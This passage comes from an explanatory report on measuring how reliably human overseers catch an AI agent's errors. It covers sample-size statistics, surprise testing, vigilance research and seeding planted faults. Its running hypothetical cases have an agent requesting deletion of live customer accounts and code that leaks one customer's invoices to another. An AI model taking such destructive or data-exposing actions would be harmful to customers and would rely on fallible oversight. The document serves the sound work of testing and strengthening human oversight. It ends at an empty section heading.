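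Finally, overseers need the authority to say no. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for an effective overseer: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the intention to reduce the risk. It excludes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default. Suppose 95 percent of overseers reject the deletion in case A, but managers overrule one in five of those rejections. The accounts then stay intact only 76 percent of the time. The test should include the manager's decision, or the claim should state that rejections are final.

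A reviewer's intention to reduce the risk can also depend on the incentives of the job. A reviewer whose bonus depends on how fast changes go live has a reason to approve them, and a test without that pressure may overstate how effective the oversight is.

### Checking the claim against the 2021 Code

Cao and colleagues wrote their 2021 code of practice as a checklist of 155 main yes-or-no questions. A "no" can be acceptable, but developers should record why they left a question unaddressed. *Human–Vehicle Integration in the Code of Practice for Automated Driving* (Wolter, Caccia Dominioni and colleagues, 2020), which describes a draft of the code, recommends involving independent evaluators with training or experience in the subject. For questions about people and vehicles, that means experience in fields such as human factors or usability. Eight of the Code's questions and sub-questions,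 paraphrased here, have clear counterparts in AI oversight, though these counterparts are inferences.

| Question for carmakers | Counterpart for AI oversight | Slot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the early assessment consider system limits as well as failures? | Does the fault list include errors that the AI makes while running as built? | F |
| Can drivers perceive the system's outputs quickly enough to react? | Does evidence of the error appear early enough to read and act on? | W |
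| Can the driver take back control at any time? | Can the overseer stop the agent partway without making matters worse? | T |
| Does the prototype represent the final design? | Do testers use the same agent and approval screen that staff will use? | T |
| How do secondary tasks affect the driver's take-over? | What other work do overseers have during the shift? | S |
| Could a driver with impaired capability control a failure? | Does the claim hold for a tired overseer at the end of a shift? | S, O |
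| Have developers considered how drivers adapt over time? | Have participants used the AI long enough to form habits? | O |
| Does the sample represent the users? | Does the sample match the list of people who do the job? | O |

The firm still has to decide for itself what counts as the harm and what share is acceptable, because these questions don't settle either. The Code also focuses on Levels 3 and 4, where the car may prompt the driver to take over when it reaches a limit. An approval request resembles that prompt, but it is not a warning, because the agent in case A would send the same request if all 1,200 accounts were inactive.

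### The complete statements

Both statements use 85 percent, taken from the RESPONSE 3 driver test, as a provisional value for X. A fault that occurs every week would require a higher value.

Case A:

> Operations staff who handle approval requests, with their usual training and the authority to refuse (O), work a normal shift with about 40 requests (S). They can use the approval screen, the full account list and its payment dates (T). During the shift, the agent asks to delete 1,200 accounts as inactive, but 30 of them are live (F). At least 85 percent of the staff (X) prevent the deletion of any live account (H). They do this after the first request and before the start of any deletion that includes a live account, even if the agent revises its request (W).

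Case B:

> The overseers are the developers who review code for this product, with their usual training and the authority to block a change (O). They review during a normal working day with other tasks to do (S), using the normal review page, the test results and the rest of the code (T). When a 300-line pull request lacks the check that an invoice belongs to the user's company (F), at least 85 percent of them (X) prevent the release of code that exposes one customer's invoices to another (H), and they do so between the opening of the pull request and the merge (W).

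## How many overseers to test, and how many may fail

Under both statements, at least 85 percent of overseers would prevent the harm. A firm can't test every present and future overseer, so it has to test some and infer how the rest would do. The RESPONSE 3 Code's rule of 20 people and no failures is established practice for cars. Applying the same arithmetic to AI oversight is an inference, but a safe one, because the calculation doesn't depend on what people are supervising. It does assume that the firm picks participants at random and that one person's result doesn't affect another's.

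### The rule when nobody may fail

If a share p of all overseers would cope with the fault, the chance that n overseers picked at random all cope is pⁿ. If passing requires all 20 of 20 overseers to cope, a system that only 85 percent of overseers can control would pass by luck with probability 0.85²⁰, or 3.9 percent. A worse system would pass less often.

The tester has to decide beforehand how often to risk a lucky pass. The customary limit is 5 percent, which gives a confidence level of 95 percent: the procedure credits a system with a controllability level it does not have at most one time in twenty. (That is different from a 95 percent chance that a system which passed is good enough. The latter also depends on how many poor systems people submit for testing.) The sample is large enough once pⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

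> n ≥ log 0.05 / log p

This gives 19 people for a controllability level of 85 percent, 29 for 90 percent, 59 for 95 percent and 299 for 99 percent. The number needed is about three divided by the tolerated failure rate, so halving that rate roughly doubles the sample. The same formula also gives the lowest level that a result supports. If all 20 participants cope, that level is 0.05 to the power of 1/20, or about 86 percent.

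So 19 people would be enough for the Code's 85 percent, as *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* points out. The paper's printed probabilities are slightly off, though this doesn't change the conclusion. For 18, 19 and 20 people it gives 0.0510, 0.0454 and 0.0396, whereas 0.85ⁿ comes to 0.0536, 0.0456 and 0.0388. The paper also suggests that the figure of 20 came from a two-tailed test, which guards against errors in both directions. But a test that puts half of the 5 percent in each tail would need 23 people, so it seems likelier that 20 was chosen because it is a round number.

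Weitzel (2013), in *Objektive Bewertung der Kontrollierbarkeit nicht situationsgerechter Reaktionen umfeldsensorbasierter Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, a dissertation on assessing controllability, describes the Code's use of 85 percent instead of C2's nominal 90 as a concession to the effort of testing. An AI developer who adopts the 85 percent figure would also be adopting a threshold lowered to make testing easier.

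### Allowing some failures

A tester can allow a few failures in exchange for a larger sample. The chance of a lucky pass is then the chance of seeing k failures or fewer, which means adding up the chances of exactly none, exactly one, and so on up to k:

> Σ C(n, i) × (1 − p)ⁱ × pⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ 0.05, summed over i = 0, 1, … k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick the i people who fail out of n. Take 30 people and one permitted failure, with p at 0.85. The chance that nobody fails is 0.8 percent. The chance that exactly one person fails is 30 × 0.15 × 0.85²⁹, or 4.0 percent. The total is 4.8 percent, just inside the limit. The same calculation gives the smallest sample for other cases:

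| Failures allowed | To support 85% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 30 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 40 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 50 | 76 | 153 | 773 |
| 4 | 59 | 89 | 181 | 913 |

At 85 percent, each further failure costs about ten more people. At 99 percent it costs about 150.

The share of the sample that succeeds always has to be higher than the share claimed for the population, and even official test rules have overlooked this. NHTSA's guidelines on driver distraction call for 24 participants, of whom at least 21 must keep their glances away from the road within set limits. The agency reasoned that 85 percent of the sample should pass, and 85 percent of 24 is 20.4. But three failures in 24 support a claim that only about 71 percent of the population would pass. *How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* gives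 a similar figure of around 70 percent. If exactly 85 percent of drivers could use a device within the limits, the device would pass this test half the time, and if only 80 percent could, it would still pass about one time in four. By the same calculation, the three crashes among Wiggerich's 20 Autopilot drivers support a claim that about 66 percent of such drivers would avoid crashing.

### Good systems that fail

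The 5 percent limit protects the public from poor systems that pass by chance, but it does nothing to stop a good system from failing by chance. If 95 percent of people can control a system, the chance that 20 out of 20 do so is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent, so a system that should pass will fail almost two times in three.

The table compares three tests that all support 85 percent and shows how often a system would pass each one.

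| True controllability level | 20 people, no failures | 40 people, up to 2 failures | 59 people, up to 4 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 90% | 12% | 22% | 28% |
| 95% | 36% | 68% | 83% |
| 97% | 54% | 88% | 97% |
| 99% | 82% | 99% | Over 99% |

The top row hardly changes, so a borderline system is no more likely to pass the larger tests. Testing more people gives a better chance to a system that is comfortably above the borderline. Weitzel made the same calculation for a claim of 90 percent. With 29 drivers and no failures allowed, a system that 99 percent of drivers can control still fails one time in four. With 103 drivers and up to five failures allowed, it almost always passes.

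A firm should look up its best guess at the true level in such a table before it fixes the sample size. A tester can specify an effect size, as Weitzel did, and then use ordinary power analysis to calculate the chance of detecting an effect of that size. The BMW paper on participant numbers says this analysis can't be used here because nobody has specified the size. If pilot trials suggest that roughly 95 percent of staff would catch the fault in case A, a 20-person test is a poor choice, because the staff will probably fail it and the firm will learn very little from the result.

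The BMW paper recommends 59 participants, partly because a few people in a sample that size will fail for reasons that have little to do with the system. A sample of 59 is also useful because the result supports a level of 95 percent if nobody fails, 90 percent if one person fails, and still 85 percent if four do. The firm can determine the level from the number of failures as long as it chose the number of participants in advance and tested all of them.

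### Mistakes that inflate the result

Suppose 20 overseers take the test in case A and one of them approves the deletion. The table allows one failure in 30, so the firm tests ten more people, who all succeed, and reports 29 out of 30. This gives the firm two chances to pass. If the true success rate is 85 percent, it had a 3.9 percent chance of passing with the first 20 people and a further 2.7 percent chance of passing after the extension, for a total of 6.6 percent. If it was also prepared to go on to 40 and then 50 people, the total is 9.7 percent, almost twice its stated limit. For this reason, the BMW paper advises against adding people.

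Extending a test is fine if the plan allows for it from the start. For example, a firm could plan to test 25 people and pass the system if none fails. If exactly one fails, the firm tests six more and passes the system only if all six succeed. Under this plan, a system whose overseers succeed 85 percent of the time has a 4.6 percent chance of passing by luck. A system at 95 percent passes about 55 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent under the 20-person rule.

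Dropping awkward participants has a similar effect. Suppose 29 of 30 people succeed and the other one seems to have misunderstood the task. Without that person, the result is 29 of 29, which supports 90 percent instead of 85. The BMW paper gives the example of a participant who understands the system but can't explain it clearly enough in the interview. Such people stay in the count because the population contains them too.

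A participant can be left out of the count if the fault never reached them, for instance because the approval screen crashed. Whoever decides this should not know how well the participant was doing. Even excluding runs for technical reasons can distort the result. In Weitzel's track tests, the sensors often gave contradictory readings when one car closed in on another quickly at short range, and many runs were unusable. Those are the conditions just before a crash, so the lost runs may have been more dangerous than the rest.

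Pooling results from different faults overstates the evidence for each one. If ten people catch live accounts in a deletion list and ten others catch records that the law protects, the pooled result of 20 out of 20 seems to support a success rate of at least 86 percent. But each fault was tested on only ten people, which supports a rate of at least 74 percent. Testing each fault separately soon takes many people because, as Weitzel notes, the number of participants multiplies with the number of critical situations. If each person meets only one fault, testing five faults with 59 people each takes 295 people. Using 20 people per fault would cut this to 100, but if the true success rate is 95 percent for every fault, the chance of passing all five tests with no misses is only about 0.6 percent.

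Giving each reviewer many planted defects reduces the number of people needed, but results from the same person are not independent. If ten reviewers each check ten pull requests with a planted defect, there are 100 trials, but a careful reviewer will tend to do well on all ten and a hurried one badly on all ten. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how 36 people checked the work of AI agents, found such person-specific patterns, along with large differences in detection between tasks. The standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same person. If ρ is 0.3, the 100 trials are equivalent to 100 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 27 independent ones. If the reviewers caught every defect, 100 independent trials would support a detection rate of at least 97 percent with 95 percent confidence,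 but 27 would support a minimum of just under 90 percent.

Adding more faults per person soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.3, ten reviewers can never be worth more than 10 / 0.3, or about 33 independent trials, however many faults each one reviews. The tester also needs to know the correlation and can't estimate it well from ten people. If all 100 trials succeed, the tester can't estimate it at all, because the results don't vary. It is safer to count people instead of trials, also because only the first fault surprises each person. Ten successes out of ten people supports a success rate of only 74 percent.

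### Whether 85 percent is ever enough

Whether a level of risk is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and how often the fault occurs. ISO 26262 requires engineers to eliminate only unreasonable risk. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) quotes the standard's definition of unreasonable risk: risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". This definition leaves much open to interpretation. In *Absicherungsstrategien für Fahrerassistenzsysteme mit Umfeldwahrnehmung*, a report for Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, Weitzel, Winner and colleagues (2014) observe that the risk society accepts on the roads follows implicitly from what cars and drivers can currently do, and may not be written down anywhere.

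AI developers have even less guidance, because the standard's severity classes cover only injuries, not lost customer data or leaked invoices. A firm must decide for itself how many harms it would accept over a given period. It can then calculate what share of faults its overseers may miss. If work is spread evenly across overseers, the number of harms equals the number of faults that reach them multiplied by the share they miss.

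| How often the fault reaches an overseer | Harm if 85% cope | Harm if 95% cope | Harm if 99% cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | Once in 67 years | Once in 200 years | Once in 1,000 years |
| Once a year | Once in 7 years | Once in 20 years | Once in 100 years |
| Once a month | About twice a year | Once in 20 months | Once in 8 years |
| Every working day | 38 times a year | 13 times a year | 2 or 3 times a year |

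A level of 85 percent can be enough for a fault that is rare or whose harm is easy to repair. In case A, suppose the agent puts live accounts on its deletion list twice a year, and the firm will accept a permanent loss of customers' data at most once in ten years. Overseers may then miss at most one such list in 20, so the firm needs a level of 95 percent and at least 59 participants. If the firm could instead restore deleted accounts within the hour, and would accept doing so once a year, a level of 50 percent would be enough, and five successes out of five would support it.

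The acceptable failure rate also differs between a firm that uses an agent and the agent's developer. A single firm may tolerate a fault that turns up once in ten years and causes harm once in 67 years. If 1,000 firms use the same agent, its developer should expect about 15 harms a year. A developer who tells customers that they can always override the agent should therefore base the threshold on the total harm expected across all customers, as a carmaker has to do across all the cars it sells.

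Case B is more demanding. Suppose the firm's developers review 2,000 pull requests a year and one in 500, or four a year, lacks the ownership check. If the firm will accept one leak of customers' invoices every 25 years, reviewers may miss only one in a hundred of these faulty requests. The firm would then need a level of 99 percent and would have to test 299 reviewers, far more than most firms employ.

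### When 99 percent is needed and 299 people are out of reach

The BMW paper describes driver studies with more than 100 participants as impossible in practice. That is plausible on a test track, where each person needs a car and several staff for most of an hour. But online studies can be larger. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), researchers recruited 475 people, who each rated 42 examples without assistance in sessions of one or two hours. A pass/fail test with that many people could support a claim of a 99 percent pass rate even if one person failed. So a developer whose overseers are members of the public could run a test of the required size. But paid online raters can't stand in for a firm's operations staff or its developers, and there is a real shortage of those people to test.

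A firm with a small workforce can test fewer overseers, because each person tested leaves one fewer whose performance must be estimated. If a firm has only 40 overseers and tests a random sample of them, 13 successes out of 13 are enough to show that at least 34 of the 40 (85 percent) would catch the fault. A large workforce would require 19 out of 19. The smaller number assumes that each person would either always catch the fault or always miss it. In reality the same reviewer may catch it one day and miss it another, so even a test of all 40 would not settle how the team will do next time.

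Carmakers usually turn to experts at this point. EUCAR (2022), the European carmakers' research council, allows this in its newer code for automated driving, as does the RESPONSE 3 Code. Galaske, Farid and Bengler, in *Influence of Expertise on the Judgment of Controllability*, examined whether experts' judgements are precise enough to replace a test. They put 19 BMW employees who had worked on controllability assessments into a driving simulator, along with 33 people with little or no experience of driver assistance. In one type of scenario, an assistance system pulled the steering to the right on a straight road. In the other, a highly automated car warned of an obstacle while the driver was busy with a visual search task, and oncoming traffic meant the driver could avoid the obstacle only by braking. Everyone drove four scenarios twice and rated how disturbing or dangerous each was.

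The spread of the experts' ratings differed significantly from that of the ordinary drivers' in only one of the eight runs, which could easily be chance, so there is little sign that expertise made judgements more precise. Repeating a scenario also changed both groups' ratings by similar amounts, so experience did not stop the experts from getting used to a hazard. The experts did tend to be stricter, with higher average ratings in all eight runs, though the difference was significant in only three. Galaske and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts can't deliver the same certainty with fewer people, but that the experts' strictness might help to weed out bad designs early.

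The study compared 19 people with 33, so it would miss a moderate difference in spread. It also measured agreement, and nobody knew the correct rating, so the experts may have been more accurate without agreeing more with each other. Even so, the study does not support letting a few experts certify the 99 percent that a test of 100 drivers could not. The same caution seems right for a panel of senior engineers asked whether their colleagues would notice a missing ownership check, because the panel knows where the defect is and so finds it hard to imagine missing it.

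Another approach is to get more information from each participant. A pass/fail result treats a driver who stopped ten metres short the same as one who stopped ten centimetres short. In Weitzel's track tests, participants followed a vehicle that braked without good reason, and Weitzel recorded how close each driver came to it. By fitting a normal distribution (the bell curve) to these distances, with cautious allowances for its average and spread, Weitzel estimated an upper limit on the share of drivers in the wider population who would have crashed. When the vehicle braked partially, the limit from 12 drivers was 3 percent. A pass/fail count, even if all 12 had passed, would have shown only that at least 78 percent of drivers would pass. With full braking, the distances for another 12 drivers varied so widely that the limit was 23 percent.

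The gain depends on the shape of the curve far from its centre, where a dozen people provide no data. Suppose the average margin is three standard deviations above a collision. A normal distribution then predicts one crash in about 740 drivers, but other distributions with the same average and spread allow as many as one in ten. For AI oversight, one could record how much of the intervention window remained when each overseer stopped the agent. But an overseer who never notices the error has no margin to record, so the curve leaves out exactly the people who matter.

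A statistical model can also combine results from many faults to estimate how hard each fault is and how good each overseer is. It makes better use of repeated trials than a simple count does, and *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that both fault difficulty and overseer skill matter in practice. But the model pulls the estimate for a thinly tested fault towards the average of the others. If the missing ownership check in case B is much harder to spot than the typical defect, the model will underestimate its difficulty. It is safer to use such models to decide which faults deserve a full test. Weitzel and colleagues propose something similar for driving, weighting each situation by how often it occurs and how many drivers would lose control in it.

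Engineers who test mechanical parts can also raise the load so that failures come sooner. Weitzel and colleagues looked for an equivalent in driver assistance and knew of none. A limited version may be possible for AI oversight, though this is an inference. If 59 out of 59 overseers catch ten live accounts among 1,200, they would presumably do at least as well with 30. The result supports a 95 percent success rate for the harder fault and a higher rate for the easier one, but no formula gives how much higher.

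Having two people check the work may not be enough to reach 99 percent, because reviewers who share the same training and the same screen tend to overlook the same errors. If each misses 10 percent of errors independently, both miss only 1 percent. With a correlation of 0.3 between their misses, both miss 3.7 percent, so the pair catches about 96 percent. To claim 99 percent for pairs, the firm would have to test 299 pairs.

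The remaining option is to rely less on the overseer. In case B, the firm could add an automated test that logs in as a user from another company and tries to download the invoice. If the test stops nine out of ten such defects, only 0.4 a year reach a reviewer instead of four. Reviewers then have to catch 90 percent of those defects to keep leaks down to one in 25 years, which the firm can test with 29 people. The firm can also run the automated test thousands of times at almost no cost, without having to surprise any reviewers. But the defects that the automated test misses may also be harder for people to see, so the firm should choose the seeded fault for the 29 reviewers from among them.

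Any such change alters what the overseer sees, so the earlier result may no longer apply. Weitzel and colleagues note that a driver test is strictly valid only for the situation tested, and that a company may have to repeat it when the system changes. This is also true of changes that seem to be improvements. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a redesigned display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

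## Hiding the fault so that overseers meet it as they would at work

A firm that recruits 59 overseers for case A can still waste the test by letting them know what it is about. An employee who hears that one of today's deletion requests contains live accounts will open the full list and read the payment column. On an ordinary workday, the same employee has approved 30 sound requests since the morning and has no reason to suspect the next one. Testing warned employees shows whether they can find the error when they look for it, but the claim in case A is about whether they catch it during ordinary work.

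Unlike an overseer at work, a participant who has been warned expects an error. The participant also usually sees errors more often, has not spent weeks watching the AI get things right, and is less likely to be tired or bored. Researchers have studied these effects mostly in pilots, radiologists and people searching for shapes on a screen, so applying them to AI overseers is an inference.

### Expecting an error

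Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, gave 20 airline pilots the same emergency twice in a flight simulator. The emergency was an aerodynamic stall, in which the wings lose lift and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover, and the pilots had just practised this. Before one stall, the researchers told the pilots it would happen when they crossed a landmark. Before the other, they said the experiment had moved on to motion illusions, and the stall came about five seconds before the landmark. Half of the pilots had the announced stall first.

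| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it, stall announced | Pilots who did it, stall unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Begin by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Keep the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the pitch trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Of the same 20 pilots, 80 percent made the correct first move when they expected the stall, but only 30 percent did when it surprised them. Their average time to first react rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. Distraction may explain some of the difference, because the researchers had pilots look away from the instruments just before the surprise stall. All 20 recovered both times without coming near the aircraft's safety limits, so a pass criterion based on that outcome would have shown no effect of surprise.

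Schroeder, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Several Stall Models for Commercial Transport Training*, briefed 45 airline pilots on the stall recovery procedure, then told them to expect an aborted landing. Before the pilots reached that point, a sudden 74-knot tailwind stalled the simulated plane. All 45 recovered, but only ten followed the whole procedure. One pilot kept saying "get the nose down" without doing it, and afterwards could not explain why. The study had no announced stall for comparison, and pilots had long practised an older procedure that relied on engine thrust, so surprise may not account for every failure. But that pilot's experience suggests that surprise can interfere with the response even when someone has recognised the problem.

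### Meeting errors rarely

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in the first laboratory experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7 percent of targets when half of the trials contained one and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

Experts can miss more in their normal work than in a test they know about. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms with known answers, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal screening work of 14 radiologists. They spread the mammograms over nine months, so the share of cancers in the radiologists' work rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. Nine months after that, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a session of about three hours. They knew it was a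 study, and half of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers at work and 12 percent in the session. Seven of the 15 cancers missed at work were found by all six readers in the session.

Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two conditions differed in more than how rare cancer was, since one was a clinic with real patients and the other an exercise. They argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, which would have reduced the gap. Separating these causes matters less to someone planning a test, because an open test of AI overseers would differ from their work in all the same ways. If the hospital had relied on the open session, it would have concluded that its radiologists found 88 percent of these cancers, when they found 70 percent at work.

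Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people shift strongly towards answering "nothing there", with no reliable change in their ability to tell a target from a harmless item. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that people also give up earlier when threats in X-ray images are rare, looking at fewer objects before they decide.

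If people overseeing AI behave the same way, a test full of planted errors will make them more willing to reject any output. They will catch more errors than they would at work, and they may also reject more correct outputs. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in studies that told participants after every trial whether they had been right. Someone who approves deletion requests rarely finds out, so the test shouldn't tell participants whether each decision was right.

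### Trusting a system that has been right so far

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people noticed failures in an automated monitoring system. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were worse at detecting its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether or not the system's reliability varied. A test that relieves overseers of their other duties could therefore remove the effect it is meant to measure.

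The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that both experts and beginners become complacent, and that simple practice does not overcome this. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* describes an extreme case: operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours underestimate the chance of an error.

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* cites research showing that people have difficulty telling accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, especially as systems become more advanced. This may be because overseers trust a better system more, because its remaining errors are harder to see, or both. Comparing how often people catch the same error with and without a warning would help to distinguish these explanations.

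### Fatigue and wandering attention

People also get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch for them. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports several studies in which nobody could sustain efficient attention for hours. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to attention drifting from the task.

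This doesn't fit well with the finding by Caruso and colleagues that rarity mainly changes how readily people answer "nothing there". The disagreement matters for improving oversight, because breaks might help people whose attention wanders but wouldn't necessarily change what they expect to find. A tester doesn't have to resolve the disagreement, as long as the test includes the late hours of a shift and the dull stretches of the job.

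### The surprise test, step by step

Driving and aviation researchers have long used the elements of the following procedure. Its adaptation to case A is an inference.

The tester begins with a description of the study that is true but incomplete, like the one Wiggerich gave drivers. In case A, the firm could tell staff that it will study how they work with the database agent over the next month. Landman and Schroeder and their colleagues went further and told pilots about tasks that would never take place. This worked well, and some of Landman's pilots said they were off guard because they believed a new phase had begun. But employees may not believe a firm's next description if it has lied to them before, so the firm should leave out details instead of inventing them.

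A fault-free period follows, long enough to build normal trust. The 20 minutes in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues and the half-hour in the driving studies are useful guides for continuous monitoring, but not for requests that arrive one at a time. Staff who handle 40 requests in an eight-hour shift receive one every 12 minutes, so 20 minutes would cover only one or two. It is better to measure the period in outputs than in minutes. Employees who have used the agent for months already have whatever trust the job produces, and the tester only has to avoid disturbing it. New employees need several shifts of ordinary work before the test. The tester should check the agent's outputs for natural errors during this period, because an employee who catches one will be more alert the next day.

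Each participant then meets the planted fault once, at a point they can't predict. The tester could pick a random request from the second week for each person, which would also spread the faults across early and late hours. Unlike drivers on a test track, colleagues talk to each other, and someone who finds 30 live accounts in a deletion list will probably tell the others. The firm can reduce this problem by testing people in the same office on the same day and asking anyone who reports the fault not to discuss it until the study ends. If later participants do much better than earlier ones, they have probably heard about the fault.

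Researchers should not visibly watch participants. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) mentions an experiment in which people found more targets when researchers filmed them. Researchers can instead use the logs that the approval system already keeps, which are less intrusive.

Afterwards, the tester asks whether the participant suspected a test. Landman and colleagues waited until both stalls were over to ask this, so that the question wouldn't raise suspicion, and all 20 pilots said they had not expected the surprise stall. An open question, such as what the participant thought the study was about, should come before the direct one. The tester should also ask when the suspicion began, because a participant who found the live accounts and only then wondered whether they were a test was still surprised by the fault, unlike one who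 had heard a rumour beforehand.

The firm should decide beforehand how to count results from overseers who suspected a test before the fault appeared. Suppose 57 of 59 overseers stop the deletion, and six of those 57 had suspected a test. Without the six, the result is 51 out of 53. Both results support a controllability level of 85 percent, so excluding the six doesn't change the claim. If the two results led to different verdicts, the firm should rely on the less favourable one.

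Finally, the tester debriefs participants by explaining the planted fault, the reason for hiding it and what happened to the data. Participants can then ask questions and object.

### Why each person gives only one surprise

An overseer who has met one planted error knows there may be another. Suppose 59 overseers each meet five planted errors. On the first, 45 succeed (76 percent), and on each of the other four, 56 succeed (95 percent). The pooled success rate is 91 percent (269 of 295), although only 76 percent succeeded when the error was unexpected. The pass criterion should therefore apply only to each overseer's first trial.

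Later trials can answer other questions if the tester reports them separately and in order. The most informative is a warned repeat, in which the tester tells the overseer that one of the next few requests contains an error of the same kind. The details have to change so that the overseer can't catch the error from memory. If most people who missed the surprise fault catch the warned one, the screen shows enough evidence and the problem is expectation or attention. If they miss that one too, the firm should look at its training or the screen. The warned trial has to come after the surprise, because otherwise it would give the surprise away.

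Trials with different faults can show which types are hardest to catch. The order of the faults should vary between participants, so that no fault looks easy merely because it always comes last, when people are already alert.

It may be possible to surprise someone twice. Half of Landman's pilots had already experienced the announced stall when the unannounced one surprised them, though this took an elaborate cover story. The radiologists each read several planted mammograms, in some cases months apart, and none reported recognising one. A long gap and a different type of fault might restore enough surprise for a second trial, but the tester would have to show that second trials give the same results as first trials before combining the two.

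### Making planted errors look natural

An overseer can catch a badly made fault for the wrong reason. In case A, 30 live accounts that a tester typed in by hand might all have the same creation date or sit together at the end of the list. In case B, someone who deletes the ownership check from finished code might leave a comment that describes the check.

The safest fault to plant is an error the agent has really made. The tester can replay it with new names and dates, keeping the agent's own wording and layout. If no suitable error exists, the tester can run the agent on similar tasks until it makes one. Editing a correct output is the last resort, and the edited version then needs the same polish as the rest. Evans and colleagues gave their planted mammograms invented names and identification numbers but kept each patient's true year of birth. They also planted healthy cases, so that a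 radiologist who recognised a planted case still wouldn't know whether it was healthy. A firm can also plant some correct requests for the same reason.

A collection of errors that reviewers caught, however, will contain too many easy ones. Evans and colleagues partly avoided this by including mammograms that earlier readers had passed as healthy, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The AI equivalent is an error that an overseer approved and that only an audit or a customer's complaint later revealed.

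People outside the study should then check the result. One way is to show them 40 pairs of errors, each with one natural and one planted, and ask which is planted. Someone who guesses will get about 20 right, and 26 or more only 4 percent of the time. A score of 26 or more therefore suggests that the planted errors look different. A lower score is weaker evidence that they look alike, because a checker who can spot the planted error in 60 percent of pairs would reach 26 only about one time in three. Using several checkers and more pairs would give a firmer answer.

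A planted fault can look natural and still be easier to find than a natural one. To check for this, the tester can ask a separate group of people, warned that there are faults, to search for both kinds. If they find 90 percent of the planted faults but only 60 percent of the natural ones, the planted faults are too easy to find.

In *Reduced low-prevalence visual search detriment with increasing age*, people looked for guns among everyday objects. Two experts, who were also the study's authors, inspected every image and replaced those they judged too easy or too difficult. This arrangement is convenient but leaves nobody to challenge their judgement. Removing difficult cases also needs care, because a fault that is hard but possible to find may be the one that matters most.

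### Baggage screening: planted threats in live work

Airports have tested security screeners this way on the job for years. Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require a system called threat image projection, or TIP. While a screener inspects X-ray images of passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a weapon or explosive to one. When the screener reports it, the software immediately shows that the threat was not real. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

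TIP tests the actual screeners at their normal pace, with real bags around the planted one. The tester knows the right answer, and a miss endangers nobody because the threat exists only on the screen. Each screener also sees enough planted threats for a monthly score, which a single surprise trial can't provide.

The main weakness of planting threats as a measurement is that it changes how people search. Becker and colleagues showed this in the laboratory with 160 students, who looked for a rare T or O among similar shapes. Extra trials with a planted letter helped the students find that letter in the ordinary trials too, and the improvement grew the more often it was planted. They got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted. In another experiment, which used eye tracking, planting raised detection from 68 to 76 percent, and people looked first at shapes that resembled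 the letter planted most often.

A screener's TIP score may therefore predict how well they detect the kinds of weapon in the image library but be a poor guide to how well they detect unfamiliar ones. Real bombs are so rare that almost every bomb a screener sees is a projection, so the score also reflects how often the software projects them. In case A, a firm that keeps planting live accounts will teach its staff to read the payment column, but they may still approve deleting records that the law protects.

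Projection can also leave visual clues, such as a gun that extends past the edge of the bag, and screeners may come to recognise images from a small library. Undercover testers who carry a dummy weapon in a real bag avoid these clues but can run far fewer trials. TIP scores need an outside check of this kind, since *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates for baggage screeners that reach 95 percent at the extreme.

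It is less clear how much planted targets improve the work itself. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues found better detection without more false alarms, but in a much simpler task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve detection beyond what a second reader achieves. A firm that seeds errors permanently can count any extra alertness as part of its safeguard. If it seeds them only for a test before release, the alertness will disappear afterwards, and the test will have overstated how well overseers perform.

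### Consent, safety and blame

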